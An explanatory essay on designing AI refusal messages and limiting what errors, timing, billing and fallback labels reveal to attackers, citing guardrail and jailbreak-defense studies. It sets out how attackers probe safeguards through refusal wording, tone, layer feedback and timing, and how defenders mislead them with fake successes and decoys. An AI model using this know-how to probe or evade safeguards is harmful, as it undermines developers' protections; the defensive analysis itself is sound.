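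The third message works because it relies on the payment record and the user's own request, both of which the user can check. The researchers ran a version of this scenario five times with a fixed message and five times with FORK. The agent made the rent increase in none of the fixed-message runs and in four of the five FORK runs.

### Conditions that anyone can claim to meet

FORK's guardrail has written instructions about what its messages may reveal. One bars it from suggesting fixes that only require the caller to say something, such as confirming or authorizing the action. It has to point to independent evidence or a changed request instead. An attacker can type "I confirm" just as easily as an honest user, so the reply doesn't help the guardrail tell them apart. If the guardrail asked for confirmation and acted on it, it would be relying on what game theorists call cheap talk.

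The same problem arises in chat. If a refusal states that full answers are available to nurses, attackers will say they are nurses. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models refuse to write political messages tailored to a person's demographic profile, even when users ask to have their own views challenged. If the models agreed, anyone could get such a message by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

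A rule that bans only requests for assertions is too narrow. The explanatory message in the rent example asked for a second transaction record, which is more than an assertion, but the attacker could still forge it. The rule should depend on how much harder the condition is for an attacker to meet than for an honest user. Asking for an unverifiable claim is acceptable if the claim unlocks nothing harmful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a mayor's personal phone number. The assistant declines and invites the user to explain why they want to make contact, but offers only to help them use official channels.

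### Training a guardrail to explain itself

Man and colleagues doubted that written rules could anticipate every way to exploit a message, so they had the guardrail and an attacker take turns improving, for four rounds each. Each model improved by adding to a list of lessons in plain language, while its weights stayed fixed. The guardrail's lessons covered both what to block and what to reveal. The models trained on 65 pairs of tasks, each with one harmless and one harmful task in the same environment, so that the guardrail couldn't tell them apart by topic. The attacker had five tries at each harmful task and read every message it received.

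One lesson the guardrail learned is how to handle confidential lists, such as approved payment destinations. It may tell a user that the destination they named isn't approved, but it must not name, count, confirm or deny any others. Each denial looks harmless, but enough of them would reveal the list.

For testing, the researchers built FORK-World, a set of 677 scenarios adapted from published security tests. Of these, 474 follow the verified-user model and 203 the rogue-user model. For both attackers and honest users, each scenario gets five attempts and counts as a success if any attempt succeeds, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. The table shows results for the verified-user scenarios. "Trained" means the guardrail used its learned lessons.

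| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message, untrained | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanation, untrained | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Explanation, trained (FORK) | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| Explanation, trained against an attacker who couldn't read it | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% |

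The untrained guardrail already had the written instructions, including the ban on conditions that a caller can meet just by claiming to. Its explanations still raised attack success by 9 points and legitimate task completion by only 1.5 points. A company that relies only on a sensible style guide when adding reasons to its refusals could therefore help attackers considerably while barely helping users.

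Training removed almost all of the extra attacks and helped users much more, but it worked only when the training attacker could read the messages. This is a strong reason to test refusal text against attackers who adapt to it. With 474 scenarios, chance could easily produce the 0.8-point difference in attack success between FORK and the fixed message, but it is unlikely to explain the 9-point rise from untrained explanations.

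Training also changed what the guardrail blocked, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better messages. A separate comparison isolates that effect with a stronger guardrail model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With trained decisions and a fixed message, the agent completed 60.1 percent of legitimate tasks and attackers succeeded in 22.6 percent of scenarios. Adding the trained messages raised completed tasks to 86.1 percent and left attack success almost unchanged at 22.1 percent. This is the paper's best evidence that a refusal can explain more without helping the attacker.

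The paper also reports that, across three agents, FORK with the stronger guardrail cut average attack success from 78.4 to 14.1 percent, while the best competing guardrail cut it to 55.0 percent. Most of FORK's reduction probably comes from better decisions about what to block, since changing only the message barely affected attack success.

These results apply to jailbreaks only in part:

- **The comparison of messages covers only the verified-user model.** There, the guardrail can explain the block by referring to what the honest user asked for, which doesn't help an attacker who wants something else. In a jailbreak, the requester may be the attacker, and advice on fixing the request goes straight to them.
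- **The rogue-user tests don't measure the effect of explanations.** FORK held attack success to between 14.7 and 34.6 percent in these scenarios, against 40.6 to 73.1 percent for competing guardrails. But the researchers didn't compare message styles there, and with no honest users in the test, they couldn't measure how much an explanation helped one.
- **The agents used tools.** Software can check whether a payment went through. Judging how much a chat answer helped someone do harm is much harder.
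- **Each trained version comes from a single training run.** Another run might have produced better or worse lessons. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two untrained guardrails.
- **The test attacker adapted only during each attempt.** An attacker who spent weeks studying the finished guardrail might find weaknesses that this one missed.

### What developers say their models should do

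Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values and behavior it wants from its models, requires Claude to be open about not helping but doesn't require it to give its reasons. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but warns that the model's outputs may not always follow it.

OpenAI has moved toward fuller refusals. The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the assistant to be explicit when it couldn't fulfill an instruction, but its sample refusals could be very brief. When a user asked for the full text of a children's book, the sample answer was a one-sentence apology. In the October edition, the sample answer to the same request names what the assistant can't provide and offers a summary, a character list or an analysis of the themes.

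Between the two editions, OpenAI adopted a refusal style it calls "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can. OpenAI expected this to make responses more helpful and more transparent around safety boundaries, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In the October edition, only some refusals need an explanation. Its model answer to a question about multiplying a dangerous pathogen is "Sorry, I can't help with that", with a note that a hard refusal suits malicious intent. For a question about building a bomb, the model answer briefly explains that instructions could cause real-world harm and offers to discuss safe engineering.

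OpenAI has a stricter rule for cases where local law requires the assistant to omit information that OpenAI's own rules would allow. The assistant must then state in every response what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the content. A similar rule could work for safety refusals, which would give the category and the general reason but withhold the details.

If a model varies its refusal message with the user's apparent intent, an attacker can learn from the tone how well a disguise is working. A friendly list of alternatives means the model took the request as innocent, and a curt refusal means it didn't, so the attacker can adjust the request until the tone improves. The tone reveals this even though the alternatives themselves may be harmless. A developer could reduce this leak by giving the same style of refusal to every request in a dangerous category.

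These rules also cover only part of what users see. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes monitoring and other layers. When a separate classifier stops a request, the user may see a fixed notice that the main model didn't write, so a company needs a policy for those notices as well.

### Unexplained refusals and verified access

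One reason to explain refusals is fairness. OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can question it. A biologist who gets only "I can't help" can't tell whether the company bans the topic, distrusts the account or has made a mistake. This problem mostly affects specialists in biology and security, because their ordinary work resembles what the filters are designed to detect.

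FORK adds some evidence that uninformative refusals hinder legitimate work. In the comparison with the stronger guardrail, the agent finished the legitimate task in 58.1 percent of attempts that included a rejection when the message was fixed, and in 79.2 percent when the messages were trained. These figures come from software agents, and human users might be better at guessing what went wrong, or quicker to leave.

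How much a refusal should explain depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose 1 session in 100 is under attack and the rates from the FORK table apply. In 10,000 sessions, the trained guardrail would complete about 700 more legitimate tasks than the untrained one with a fixed message, and would let through about one more attack. Part of that gain comes from the guardrail's better decisions rather than its explanations. This would be a very good trade for a travel app, but if the attacker wanted help with a pathogen, one extra success could outweigh all 700 tasks.

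A company can avoid part of this tradeoff by giving the fuller explanation only to people it has verified. Anthropic already runs two programs that could be used for this. The Cyber Verification Program is for people whose legitimate defensive security work triggers Anthropic's safeguards, and the Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations access to its most capable models for internal research. Anthropic describes these programs as providing fewer restrictions or wider access, not more detailed refusals. But it could also tell verified researchers the specific reason for any remaining block, because it knows who they are and can hold them responsible for misuse.

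This only partly addresses the fairness argument. The life sciences program accepts only organizations, which leaves out schoolteachers, independent researchers and curious patients. Applications take time, and some models aren't covered. Opus 5.5, for example, isn't available through the cyber program. More informative refusals would also give attackers more reason to pose as researchers or take over a verified account.

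Even when verified access is available, the ordinary refusal should include at least the category of safeguard that stopped the request. Anthropic's two programs cover different fields, so a blocked user needs to know the category to choose where to apply.

### Three messages for one request

Suppose a teacher preparing a lesson for 16-year-olds asks how flu viruses become resistant to drugs, and a biology classifier blocks the question by mistake. The table breaks down three invented replies by content.

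| Part of the message | Minimal | Moderate | Too revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with this request." | "I can't help with this request." | "I can't answer this as you've worded it." |
| Category | None | "A biology safety check stopped it." | "Our check for virus modification stopped it." |
| Reason | None | "These checks sometimes stop ordinary questions, so this doesn't mean you broke a rule." | "You named a virus and asked about resistance without giving an educational purpose." |
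| What is allowed | None | "I can explain in general terms what drug resistance is and why it matters for public health." | "If you confirm that you are a teacher, I can answer in full." |
| Next step | None | "You can report a mistake here. Organizations that do life-sciences research can apply for verified access." | "Or reword your question and try again." |

In the first row, the third message reveals more than the other two. "As you've worded it" implies that different wording would work, which is useful to an attacker and may be false for everyone else. The plain version doesn't indicate whether rewording would help.

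From the word "biology" in the second row, the teacher learns that the problem is the topic and not the account. Someone trying to build a weapon already knows the topic. An attacker could learn from the narrower label which check to avoid, and that label probably means little to the teacher.

In the third row, the moderate reason reassures the teacher without describing the request that failed. The revealing reason lists three things to change, and an attacker can change all of them in the next attempt.

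In the fourth row, the moderate message offers material the company would give to anyone, so an attacker who accepts it gets nothing extra. The third message breaks the rule against assertions. Both the teacher and the attacker can claim to teach, although the attacker would have to lie to do so.

The last row gives the teacher a way to correct the mistake without probing the filter. Verified access won't help this teacher, but researchers see the same notice. Advice to reword is common, and Anthropic's help page says that editing an earlier message often helps. This advice is least risky where the filter often makes mistakes and a successful attack would do little harm.

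A company also has to decide how to respond when the same person asks again. FORK instructs its guardrail to add a useful new fact or briefly state that its position is unchanged, rather than repeat an explanation. In chat, where the requester may be the attacker, adding a fact each time would turn a moderate message into a revealing one after a few attempts. Repeating the first message word for word avoids this, and the teacher can still use the link to report a mistake.

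## Limiting what errors, timing and model fallback reveal

However carefully a company words its refusals, the rest of the response carries information too, and an attacker's software can record all of it:

- **Status codes.** Anthropic returns a classifier refusal as an ordinary successful response, with the web's standard code 200, whereas OpenAI returns an error when its cyber safeguards stop a request.
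- **Category fields.** Labels such as "cyber" give the policy area behind a refusal.
- **Response time.** Extra checks take time. Because OpenAI may hold back streamed answers from users who seem to be breaking its rules, a delay can tell them that they are under suspicion.
- **Output cut off midway.** If a check stops an answer during streaming, the user keeps the text so far, and the place where it stops hints at what the check caught.
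- **A changed model label.** An answer from a less capable model shows that a classifier flagged the request.
- **Charges.** If a company bills refusals in biology but not in cybersecurity, the bill helps reveal the category even without a category field.
- **Account action.** According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google may email a customer, limit or suspend their access, or close the account. Each step tells the customer that Google has noticed something.

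### Lessons from encryption and login pages

In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that a server's error messages can reveal the contents of encrypted text. Many encryption schemes work on blocks of fixed length, so the sender fills the last block with padding, and the server checks the padding after decrypting. If the server has a separate error message for bad padding, an attacker can learn the answer to one yes-or-no question about the hidden text from each response. With at most a few hundred questions per character, the attacker can read the message without the key. Security engineers call such a server a "padding oracle".

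The obvious fix was to return the same error for every failure. A year later Vaudenay and others showed that response time still revealed which failures came from bad padding, because servers answered sooner when they found it. The 2006 version of the web's encryption standard therefore required servers to do the same work whether or not the padding was valid. A tiny timing difference remained, and researchers exploited it in 2013.

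Login pages have a simpler version of the problem. If a page shows different errors for an unknown username and a wrong password, anyone can find out who has an account, so many sites now show only that the username or password is wrong. The site must also take the same time to respond in both cases, and its password-reset page must not confirm which addresses have accounts. This slightly inconveniences honest users. Someone who registered with a different email address may keep trying passwords, much as a wrongly blocked biologist may keep rewording a question.

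### How much one response can teach

The number of responses an attacker can tell apart limits how much they can learn from one probe. Suppose a safeguard has one of $N$ equally likely hidden configurations, and a probe can produce $k$ distinguishable responses. The response sorts the configurations into at most $k$ groups, and at least one group contains $N/k$ or more of them. In the worst case, the attacker still has at least $N/k^m$ possibilities left after $m$ probes. To be certain of identifying the configuration, the attacker needs $k^m \ge N$.

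Information theory gives the same limit in bits. If $S$ is the hidden configuration and $R$ is the response, the information that $R$ gives about $S$ is

$$
I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R\mid S) \le H(R) \le \log_2 k.
$$

Here $H(R)$ is the entropy of the response, which measures how unpredictable it is. Its maximum is $\log_2 k$, reached when all $k$ responses are equally likely. With 1,024 configurations, an attacker who sees only "blocked" or "answered" needs at least 10 probes to identify the configuration with certainty, while one who can distinguish four responses may need only 5.

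Most probes reveal much less than the limit. If an attacker expects 95 percent of probes to fail, a plain yes-or-no response reveals 0.29 bits on average.

Every observable difference that depends on the safeguard counts towards $k$, so a random request number adds nothing even though it changes every time. The possibilities multiply, so three error codes, two typical response times and two billing outcomes can produce up to 12 distinguishable responses, or 3.6 bits.

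Applying this count to current services shows how much they differ:

- Anthropic's category field has five possible values and can also be empty, so it conveys at most 2.6 bits about a refusal.
- Google's *GenerateContentResponse* lists eight reasons for blocking a prompt, or 3 bits. One of them, `JAILBREAK`, tells attackers that the service recognized the attempt as a jailbreak.
- Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that score a response for probability and severity in four categories of harm. Eight scores, each rounded to one of 11 values, could convey almost 28 bits.
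- An answer of 500 tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, could stop at any of 500 points. The stopping point could therefore convey about 9 bits.

Scores are especially useful to an attacker because they show whether a change brought an attempt closer to passing. Google's scores come from filters that its business customers configure for their own apps, which are off by default on recent models. The customer receives the scores and can hide them from the app's users. For filters that customers can't turn off, Google's documentation lists only a code.

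The number of bits a response reveals doesn't measure how much they help an attacker. If a lock with three ten-digit dials only opens or stays shut, a thief needs about 500 tries on average to open it. If it also shows which dial is the first wrong one, the thief needs about 15. The most that each try can reveal has only doubled, from one bit to two, but the thief can now solve the dials one at a time.

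### What layered safeguards should hide

An AI service with several safeguards can have the same weakness. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. Attacks on layered safeguards succeeded 71 percent of the time when attackers could see which layer had blocked them, and 33 percent of the time in a transfer test without that feedback. The attackers in the transfer test had also prepared on a different system, which may explain some of the gap.

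The tests also used open models that were probably much smaller than commercial ones, although the researchers let the safeguards block 15 percent of harmless requests, far more than a real service could. The figures therefore don't predict how often attacks on a commercial service would succeed. But a third of the attacks worked without knowing which layer had blocked a request, so hiding that information isn't enough.

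McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to give every kind of rejection the same format and response time. Their full paper, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), suggests two ways to do this. The main model can write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision, so that the wording doesn't reveal which one blocked the request. The service can also run every request through all its stages, even after an early stage has flagged it, so that an early block takes as long as a late one.

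If every stage runs, the company pays to generate answers that it will throw away, and a wrongly blocked user waits longer for a refusal. A cheaper method is to release refusals only at fixed times, say 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds after the request. The timing of each refusal then reveals at most two bits.

Random delays are weaker protection because an attacker can average them out. Suppose an extra check adds 0.2 seconds and the service adds random delays with a standard deviation of one second. An attacker who sends the same request 100 times and averages the response times reduces the noise to 0.1 seconds, which is probably low enough to detect the check.

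Streaming makes uniform behavior harder because an output check may block the answer after the user has read half of it. OpenAI's delays prevent this leak only for users it already suspects. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but an attacker has no reason to do so. Without streaming, Anthropic leaves out the partial text but still reports how many tokens the blocked model produced, so an attacker can see how far the answer got.

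### What a probing campaign costs

Hiding information raises the number of probes an attacker needs. A simple model shows how this combines with charges and bans. If a campaign takes $n$ probes, each probe costs $p$, the chance of a ban per probe is $b$ and a new account costs $a$, the expected cost is

$$
C = n\,(p + b\,a).
$$

The table uses invented numbers. In the starting case, an attacker needs 2,000 probes and refusals are free. The attacker loses one account per 100 probes, or 20 in all, and replaces each for $20.

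| Policy | Probes | Price per probe | Chance of a ban | New account | Campaign cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | $0 | 1% | $20 | $400 |
| Charge for refusals | 2,000 | $0.05 | 1% | $20 | $500 |
| Uniform responses | 10,000 | $0 | 1% | $20 | $2,000 |
| More frequent bans | 2,000 | $0 | 5% | $20 | $2,000 |
| Stricter sign-up checks | 2,000 | $0 | 1% | $200 | $4,000 |
| All four changes | 10,000 | $0.05 | 5% | $200 | $100,500 |

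No single change would stop an attacker who expects to gain $10,000. Uniform responses and stricter sign-up checks together would, because they raise the cost to $20,000. Charging for refusals makes little difference here but matters more when accounts are cheap. If a new account cost 50 cents, the charge would raise the campaign's cost from $10 to $110.

Charging for blocked requests and banning accounts affect legitimate customers very differently. Suppose a business sends a million requests a month and the service wrongly blocks 1,000 of them. A charge of 5 cents per block would total $50. But if each block carried a 1 percent chance of a ban, the business would almost certainly lose its account within the month. A developer therefore can't safely ban accounts just for reaching a certain number of blocks.

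OpenAI reduces this problem by asking businesses to attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each of their users. In cybersecurity cases, after human review and warnings, OpenAI may suspend one user instead of the whole organization. It also blocks identifiers outright for high-confidence violations, and says it currently can't unblock them. OpenAI asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which raises $a$ in the formula.

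The model leaves out several things that change the result. An attacker who practices on another company's AI model, or on a free one, needs fewer probes on the real target. A successful jailbreak may work many times, or for many people, so the effort of finding it is spread over many uses. However, Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards by considering "trust signals", so a result from one account may not hold for another.

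### Who pays for a refusal

Anthropic has changed its billing as its safeguards have developed. Its earlier page *Handle streaming refusals* told developers they would pay for output up to the point of refusal. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, requests to Fable 5 in June 2026 were free if a classifier blocked them before any output.

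According to a later help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic now bills such refusals when they come from its classifiers for biology, frontier language model development or extraction of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It chose these categories because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity refusals before any output remain free, even though probing also happens there, because charging for them would affect more people doing legitimate work.

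The size of the charge also matters. Anthropic bills a refusal like any other request, so a short probe costs very little. SpaceXAI's *Pricing* sets a fixed fee of 5 cents for a violation that its system catches before generation in one of its developer interfaces. That is about 60 times the $0.0008 that a 400-token probe would otherwise cost at the standard input price of Grok 4.7, one of the company's models.

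According to Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, Google charges for requests that return code 200 but not for those that return an error code. Under such a rule, the status code a company returns for a blocked request also determines whether the user is charged for it. A company that wants to charge attackers could bill for blocked requests and refund users who successfully report that they were blocked by mistake.

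### Showing which model answered

Developers, like users of Anthropic's own apps, can see which model answered. When one model takes over from another, a marker in the response lists both models and the category of the refusal that caused the switch.

This is more than Anthropic disclosed in June, when Bricken and colleagues described a marker without the category. If the block came before a streamed answer began, no marker appeared, although the usage record at the end showed which model had answered. The category field had three possible values then and has five now.

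If the developer has kept fallback turned on, Anthropic sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a switch. These turns carry no marker, because no model declined them, but the response still names the model that produced it. Anthropic presents this routing as a way to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. An attacker also learns less about the stronger model's safeguards from further questions in that conversation.

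OpenAI has used similar notices. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI sends flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and notifies the user. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI offered users a retry with a faster model that might be less capable. It used to tell some users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". The newer wording mentions only extra checks or content that the product can't show, which reveals less about the account's history.

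Without a label showing that a fallback model answered, a researcher comparing models would credit one model with another's answers, and a business couldn't explain a sudden drop in quality. An attacker who sees the label, however, learns at once that a classifier fired. Hiding the switch would give the most protection in biology, where an attacker can't easily check an answer, but it would also mislead legitimate biologists about which model was answering.

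### How much detail developers need

Developers need to tell a safety refusal from an outage. If both looked the same, their software would keep resending refused requests, and Anthropic warns that resending one to the same model usually leads to another refusal. Anthropic also advises developers to count refusals separately, because its refusals arrive with HTTP code 200, which ordinary error monitoring doesn't flag.

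The category helps developers decide how to respond to a refusal. Anthropic recommends a fallback model for some categories but not others. When a classifier flags a request as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, the developer should change the prompt, which may contain an innocent instruction to "show your thinking" in a fixed format. A developer who saw only a generic refusal might never find that instruction.

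Neither task requires knowing which layer fired or how close the request came to passing. A company can therefore disclose the category while making every layer within it look alike. It can also keep its explanations from adding detail by accident. For alerts about AI agents that may have done something unintended, OpenAI uses four broad types and derives each explanation's text from the type, so the text adds no further information.

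More detailed information can go to fewer people or arrive later. The table compares the main choices, which a company can combine.

| What the company provides | What a blocked attacker learns | What legitimate users and developers get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same response for every safety block | That a safeguard fired | Confirmation that it wasn't an outage | Developers can't choose a suitable fallback |
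| The category, with all layers alike | How the service classified the request | Enough to choose a fallback or an access program | Shows whether a disguise hid the topic |
| A request number that support staff can look up | Nothing beyond the block | A specific answer after a wait | Takes staff time, and attackers can ask too |
| Daily totals for each layer | Little about any one request | Early warning of a rise in false positives | Doesn't explain a particular failure |
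| The layer and score, for verified accounts only | Nothing, unless they control such an account | Full information for debugging | Makes verified accounts worth stealing |

Request numbers are already common. OpenAI asks users to include one when they report being repeatedly blocked by mistake. Its staff can then look up the details, so the original response doesn't have to contain them.

Daily totals limit what attackers learn because one number summarizes many probes. If a layer screens 1,000 requests, the number it blocks can take 1,001 values, so the total conveys at most about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per request. The company should withhold totals for accounts with little traffic, because someone who sent only one request that day would learn which layer stopped it.

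Giving verified accounts more detailed errors works only if attackers can't easily get such an account. OpenAI's cyber access program ties approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and its GPT-6 Cyber model also requires a list of approved network addresses. Restrictions like these would make a stolen password less useful for reading detailed errors. They also exclude small developers who can't complete the process, so everyone should still receive the error category and a request number.

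A company can test whether its layers look alike to a sender. It can send requests that it knows each layer will block, record everything the sender receives, including times, token counts and charges, and train a simple program to guess which layer blocked each request. If three layers each block the same number of requests, random guessing is right a third of the time. Even slightly higher accuracy is a warning, because an attacker can repeat the same request and combine the results.

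## Deciding whether to mislead or silently weaken responses

A company that makes all its blocks look alike withholds information from attackers. It could go further and give them false information, in at least three ways:

- **False success.** The service answers a forbidden request with something that looks like the help the attacker wanted but is useless.
- **Decoy.** The defender sets up a false target, such as a conversation that leads nowhere, so that the attacker spends time and money on it.
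- **Covert weakening.** The service gives real help but makes it worse on purpose, without telling the user.

Misleading or silently weakened responses fool attackers only as long as the attackers can't easily check them. Legitimate users whom a safeguard has wrongly flagged can also receive these responses, and they won't know they have reason to complain.

### Misleading an attacker who probes

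In *Concealment of Intent*, Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025) calculate how much a defender could gain by falsifying the results of an attacker's probes. In their model, the attacker has a set of harmful goals $I$ and a set $S$ of ways to disguise a request. The defender detects goal $i$ in disguise $s$ with probability $a_{i,s}$, and these probabilities must add up to a fixed capacity $c$. The attacker probes to find the disguise that works best for each goal, then uses only that one. The attacker gets 1 for a request that gets through and 0 for one that is detected.

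If the probes give true results, the attacker will find any disguise that the defender has neglected, so the defender spreads its capacity evenly. When all goals are equally likely, the attacker's equilibrium payoff is

$$
J^* = 1 - \frac{c}{|S|\,|I|},
$$

where $|S|$ and $|I|$ are the numbers of disguises and goals.

Now suppose the defender makes one disguise per goal look like a weak spot. It could do this by appearing to accept a harmful request and sending a harmless, uninformative reply, which the attacker might take for an ordinary AI mistake. The attacker then always uses that disguise, so the defender can put all its capacity there. As long as $c$ is no larger than $|I|$, the attacker's payoff falls to

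$$
J_M^* = 1 - \frac{c}{|I|}.
$$

With 20 goals, 10 disguises and a capacity of 10, an honest defender has to cover 200 combinations and detects 5 percent of attacks. A defender who misleads the attacker has to cover only 20 combinations and detects 50 percent.

Wu and colleagues prove that misleading also helps when some goals are more common than others, provided that $|S| \ge c$. In that case, their formula understates how well the honest defender can do, because the defender could concentrate on the most common goal. Correcting this reduces the advantage of misleading but doesn't reverse the result.

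The more important assumption is that the attacker believes the false results. In a zero-sum game like this one, honest persuasion gains the defender nothing, and misleading helps only because the attacker is mistaken about the defender's rule. An attacker who recognized the deception would choose any other disguise and always succeed, because the defender has left the others undefended. Misleading is therefore better than honesty only if the share of attackers who believe the false results exceeds $1/|S|$, which is 10 percent in the example.

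The model also lets the defender move capacity freely between combinations, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better detection of one disguise can improve or worsen detection of another. The model includes no legitimate users, so false positives carry no penalty.

The researchers tested the idea on four language models with 100 harmful goals and 10 disguises. They made the attacker use the combinations that the defense handled best, rather than sending false replies. The share of responses that passed the filters and helped the attacker fell by 40 percent on GPT-4 and by 71 percent on GPT-3.5, with the other two models in between. These figures measure how much an attacker loses once fooled, but not how often the deception would work.

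### False answers that end the search

Automated attackers usually rely on a judge, a model that classifies each response as a success or a failure. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system built to fool this judge. When the protected model refuses a request, a second model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a harmless reply that is presented as a full answer. For example, the reply might present a meaningless string of symbols as encoded instructions. ProAct tests the reply on a third model, which stands in for the attacker's judge, and rewrites it until that model classifies it as a success or ProAct reaches its limit on attempts. If the reply also fools the attacker's judge, the attacker's program records a success and stops.

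An ordinary filter has to block every attempt, but ProAct may need to fool an attacker only once, because an attacker who thinks an attempt worked may stop trying. In a made-up example, each attacker tries up to 20 times, and each try has a 5 percent chance of getting real help. If the service refuses the other tries, about 64 percent of attackers eventually succeed. If it answers them with false successes that fool the attacker's judge 80 percent of the time, most attackers stop too early and only about 6 percent get real help.

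Zhao and colleagues also argue that attackers learn from refusals what to change. Among attacks that eventually beat an input filter, 12 percent succeeded at the first step, 36 percent by the third and all by the fifth. But this sample excludes attacks that failed, and there was no comparison group of attackers who couldn't see the refusals, so persistence alone might explain the pattern.

The main test covered six models, four sets of harmful requests and four automated attack methods, or 96 combinations. With ProAct, attack success was below 5 percent in half of them. ProAct reduced attack success by an average of 61 percentage points on Qwen-7B, the most vulnerable model, and 11 points on GPT-5-mini, where most attacks already failed without it. Results varied most against a method that spreads its attack over a whole conversation. On one set of requests, ProAct cut that method's success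 from 76 to 3 percent on one model but only from 79 to 69 percent on another.

GPT-4.1-mini served as both the attacker's judge and ProAct's stand-in for that judge, which probably made the judge easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-5 rate how fully 100 of the false answers complied with the attacker's request. The average rating was 4.52 out of 5, so a stronger judge alone isn't enough for the attacker to identify false answers.

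These judges only read the answers. An attacker who tried to decode the symbols would find nothing, and one who had asked for software could run it. After a failed check, the attacker can go back to searching, so the false success achieves little more than a refusal would. A laboratory procedure is much harder to check.

Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct doesn't reduce a model's usefulness, because scores on an instruction-following test stayed exactly the same. But that test consists of harmless tasks that models rarely refuse, such as writing to a set length, so it barely measures the effect on users like a biology teacher whose question a safeguard wrongly blocks. ProAct responds to every refusal it detects, so the teacher would get a convincing fake answer instead of a refusal. The instructions for the model that writes these answers forbid phrases that might reveal that the answers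 don't work.

False successes can also mislead people who test AI systems for safety. An outside tester who uses a similar automated judge would report jailbreaks that never happened, and might miss a real weakness because the program stopped searching.

### Decoys that use up an attacker's effort

A decoy can help the defender even if the attacker eventually recognizes it, because the attacker can't recover the time spent on it. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the conversation into a decoy. When a request looks malicious, one AI agent stalls with vague replies and another offers general suggestions that seem like progress. Two more agents record the attack and coordinate the responses.

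The researchers tested HoneyTrap on four older models with 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns. Average attack success ranged from 6 to 14 percent across the models, compared with 11 to 26 percent for the best competing defense on each. A panel of AI judges rated HoneyTrap as misleading the attacker in 53 to 67 percent of cases. The judges rated the text of the replies, so this doesn't show that an attacker believed them.

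The evidence on wasted effort is harder to interpret. In 20-turn conversations with GPT-4, HoneyTrap raised the attacker's resource use by 57 percent compared with competing defenses. Li and colleagues also report that attackers use 19.8 times as many resources as in "baseline scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with the 57 percent figure. The added delay of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per exchange would hardly slow an automated attacker, and the defender pays for several extra model calls. An attacker who notices that the replies contain nothing usable can open a new conversation.

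To check the effect on legitimate users, the researchers tested HoneyTrap on 100 ordinary conversations about topics such as writing, mathematics and coding. They concluded that the quality of answers stayed about the same, but their table of scores doesn't include undefended models for comparison. Few of these conversations would have looked like attacks. A legitimate user whom HoneyTrap flagged would get slow, evasive answers and probably conclude that the model was bad.

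Decoys have stronger support in software security, where AI agents now search whole programs for flaws. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 such searches and found that agents took 11 times as long to check a guess about where a flaw was as to make the guess. They gave up on 63 percent of the checks they started.

Their system, RedHerring, exploits this by adding code that resembles a real flaw but that no input can ever reach. In one version, the dangerous-looking code runs only if an input $x$ satisfies

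$$
x^2 \equiv A \pmod{N},
$$

which means that $x^2$ leaves the same remainder as $A$ when divided by $N$. The defender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get $N$, then picks an $A$ for which there is no solution. Take $N = 21$ and $A = 5$. Anyone who knows that $21 = 3 \times 7$ can rule out a solution at once, because $x^2$ would have to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and no square does. In the tests, $N$ was 2,048 binary digits long. The defender could still check the decoy easily, but an attacker who didn't know the primes had no practical way to prove that it was safe.

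Zhang and colleagues put five decoys into each of 70 program versions from 33 open-source projects. Agents based on five open-weight models searched each version for up to three hours, with and without the decoys. With the decoys, the agents confirmed 38.7 to 60.4 percent fewer real flaws. Models that spent more of their effort on decoys found fewer real flaws, as the theory predicts.

The decoys worked less well when the researchers replaced the hard mathematical condition with one that an agent could rule out just by reading it, or when the code behind the condition didn't look vulnerable. Suspicion didn't always help the agents. In one search, an agent guessed by step 10 of 300 that someone had planted the new files and decided at step 15 to ignore them, yet it was still returning to them after step 200.

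Real attackers would have had some advantages over these agents. The rules barred automated tools that find crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of inputs, and such tools don't spend time on reasoning about whether code looks vulnerable. The agents also couldn't see the program's earlier versions, while attackers can usually look up an open-source project's history and might spot the change that added the decoys. Zhang and colleagues ran each setting only once and left out leading closed models such as Claude and GPT, which refuse this kind of work.

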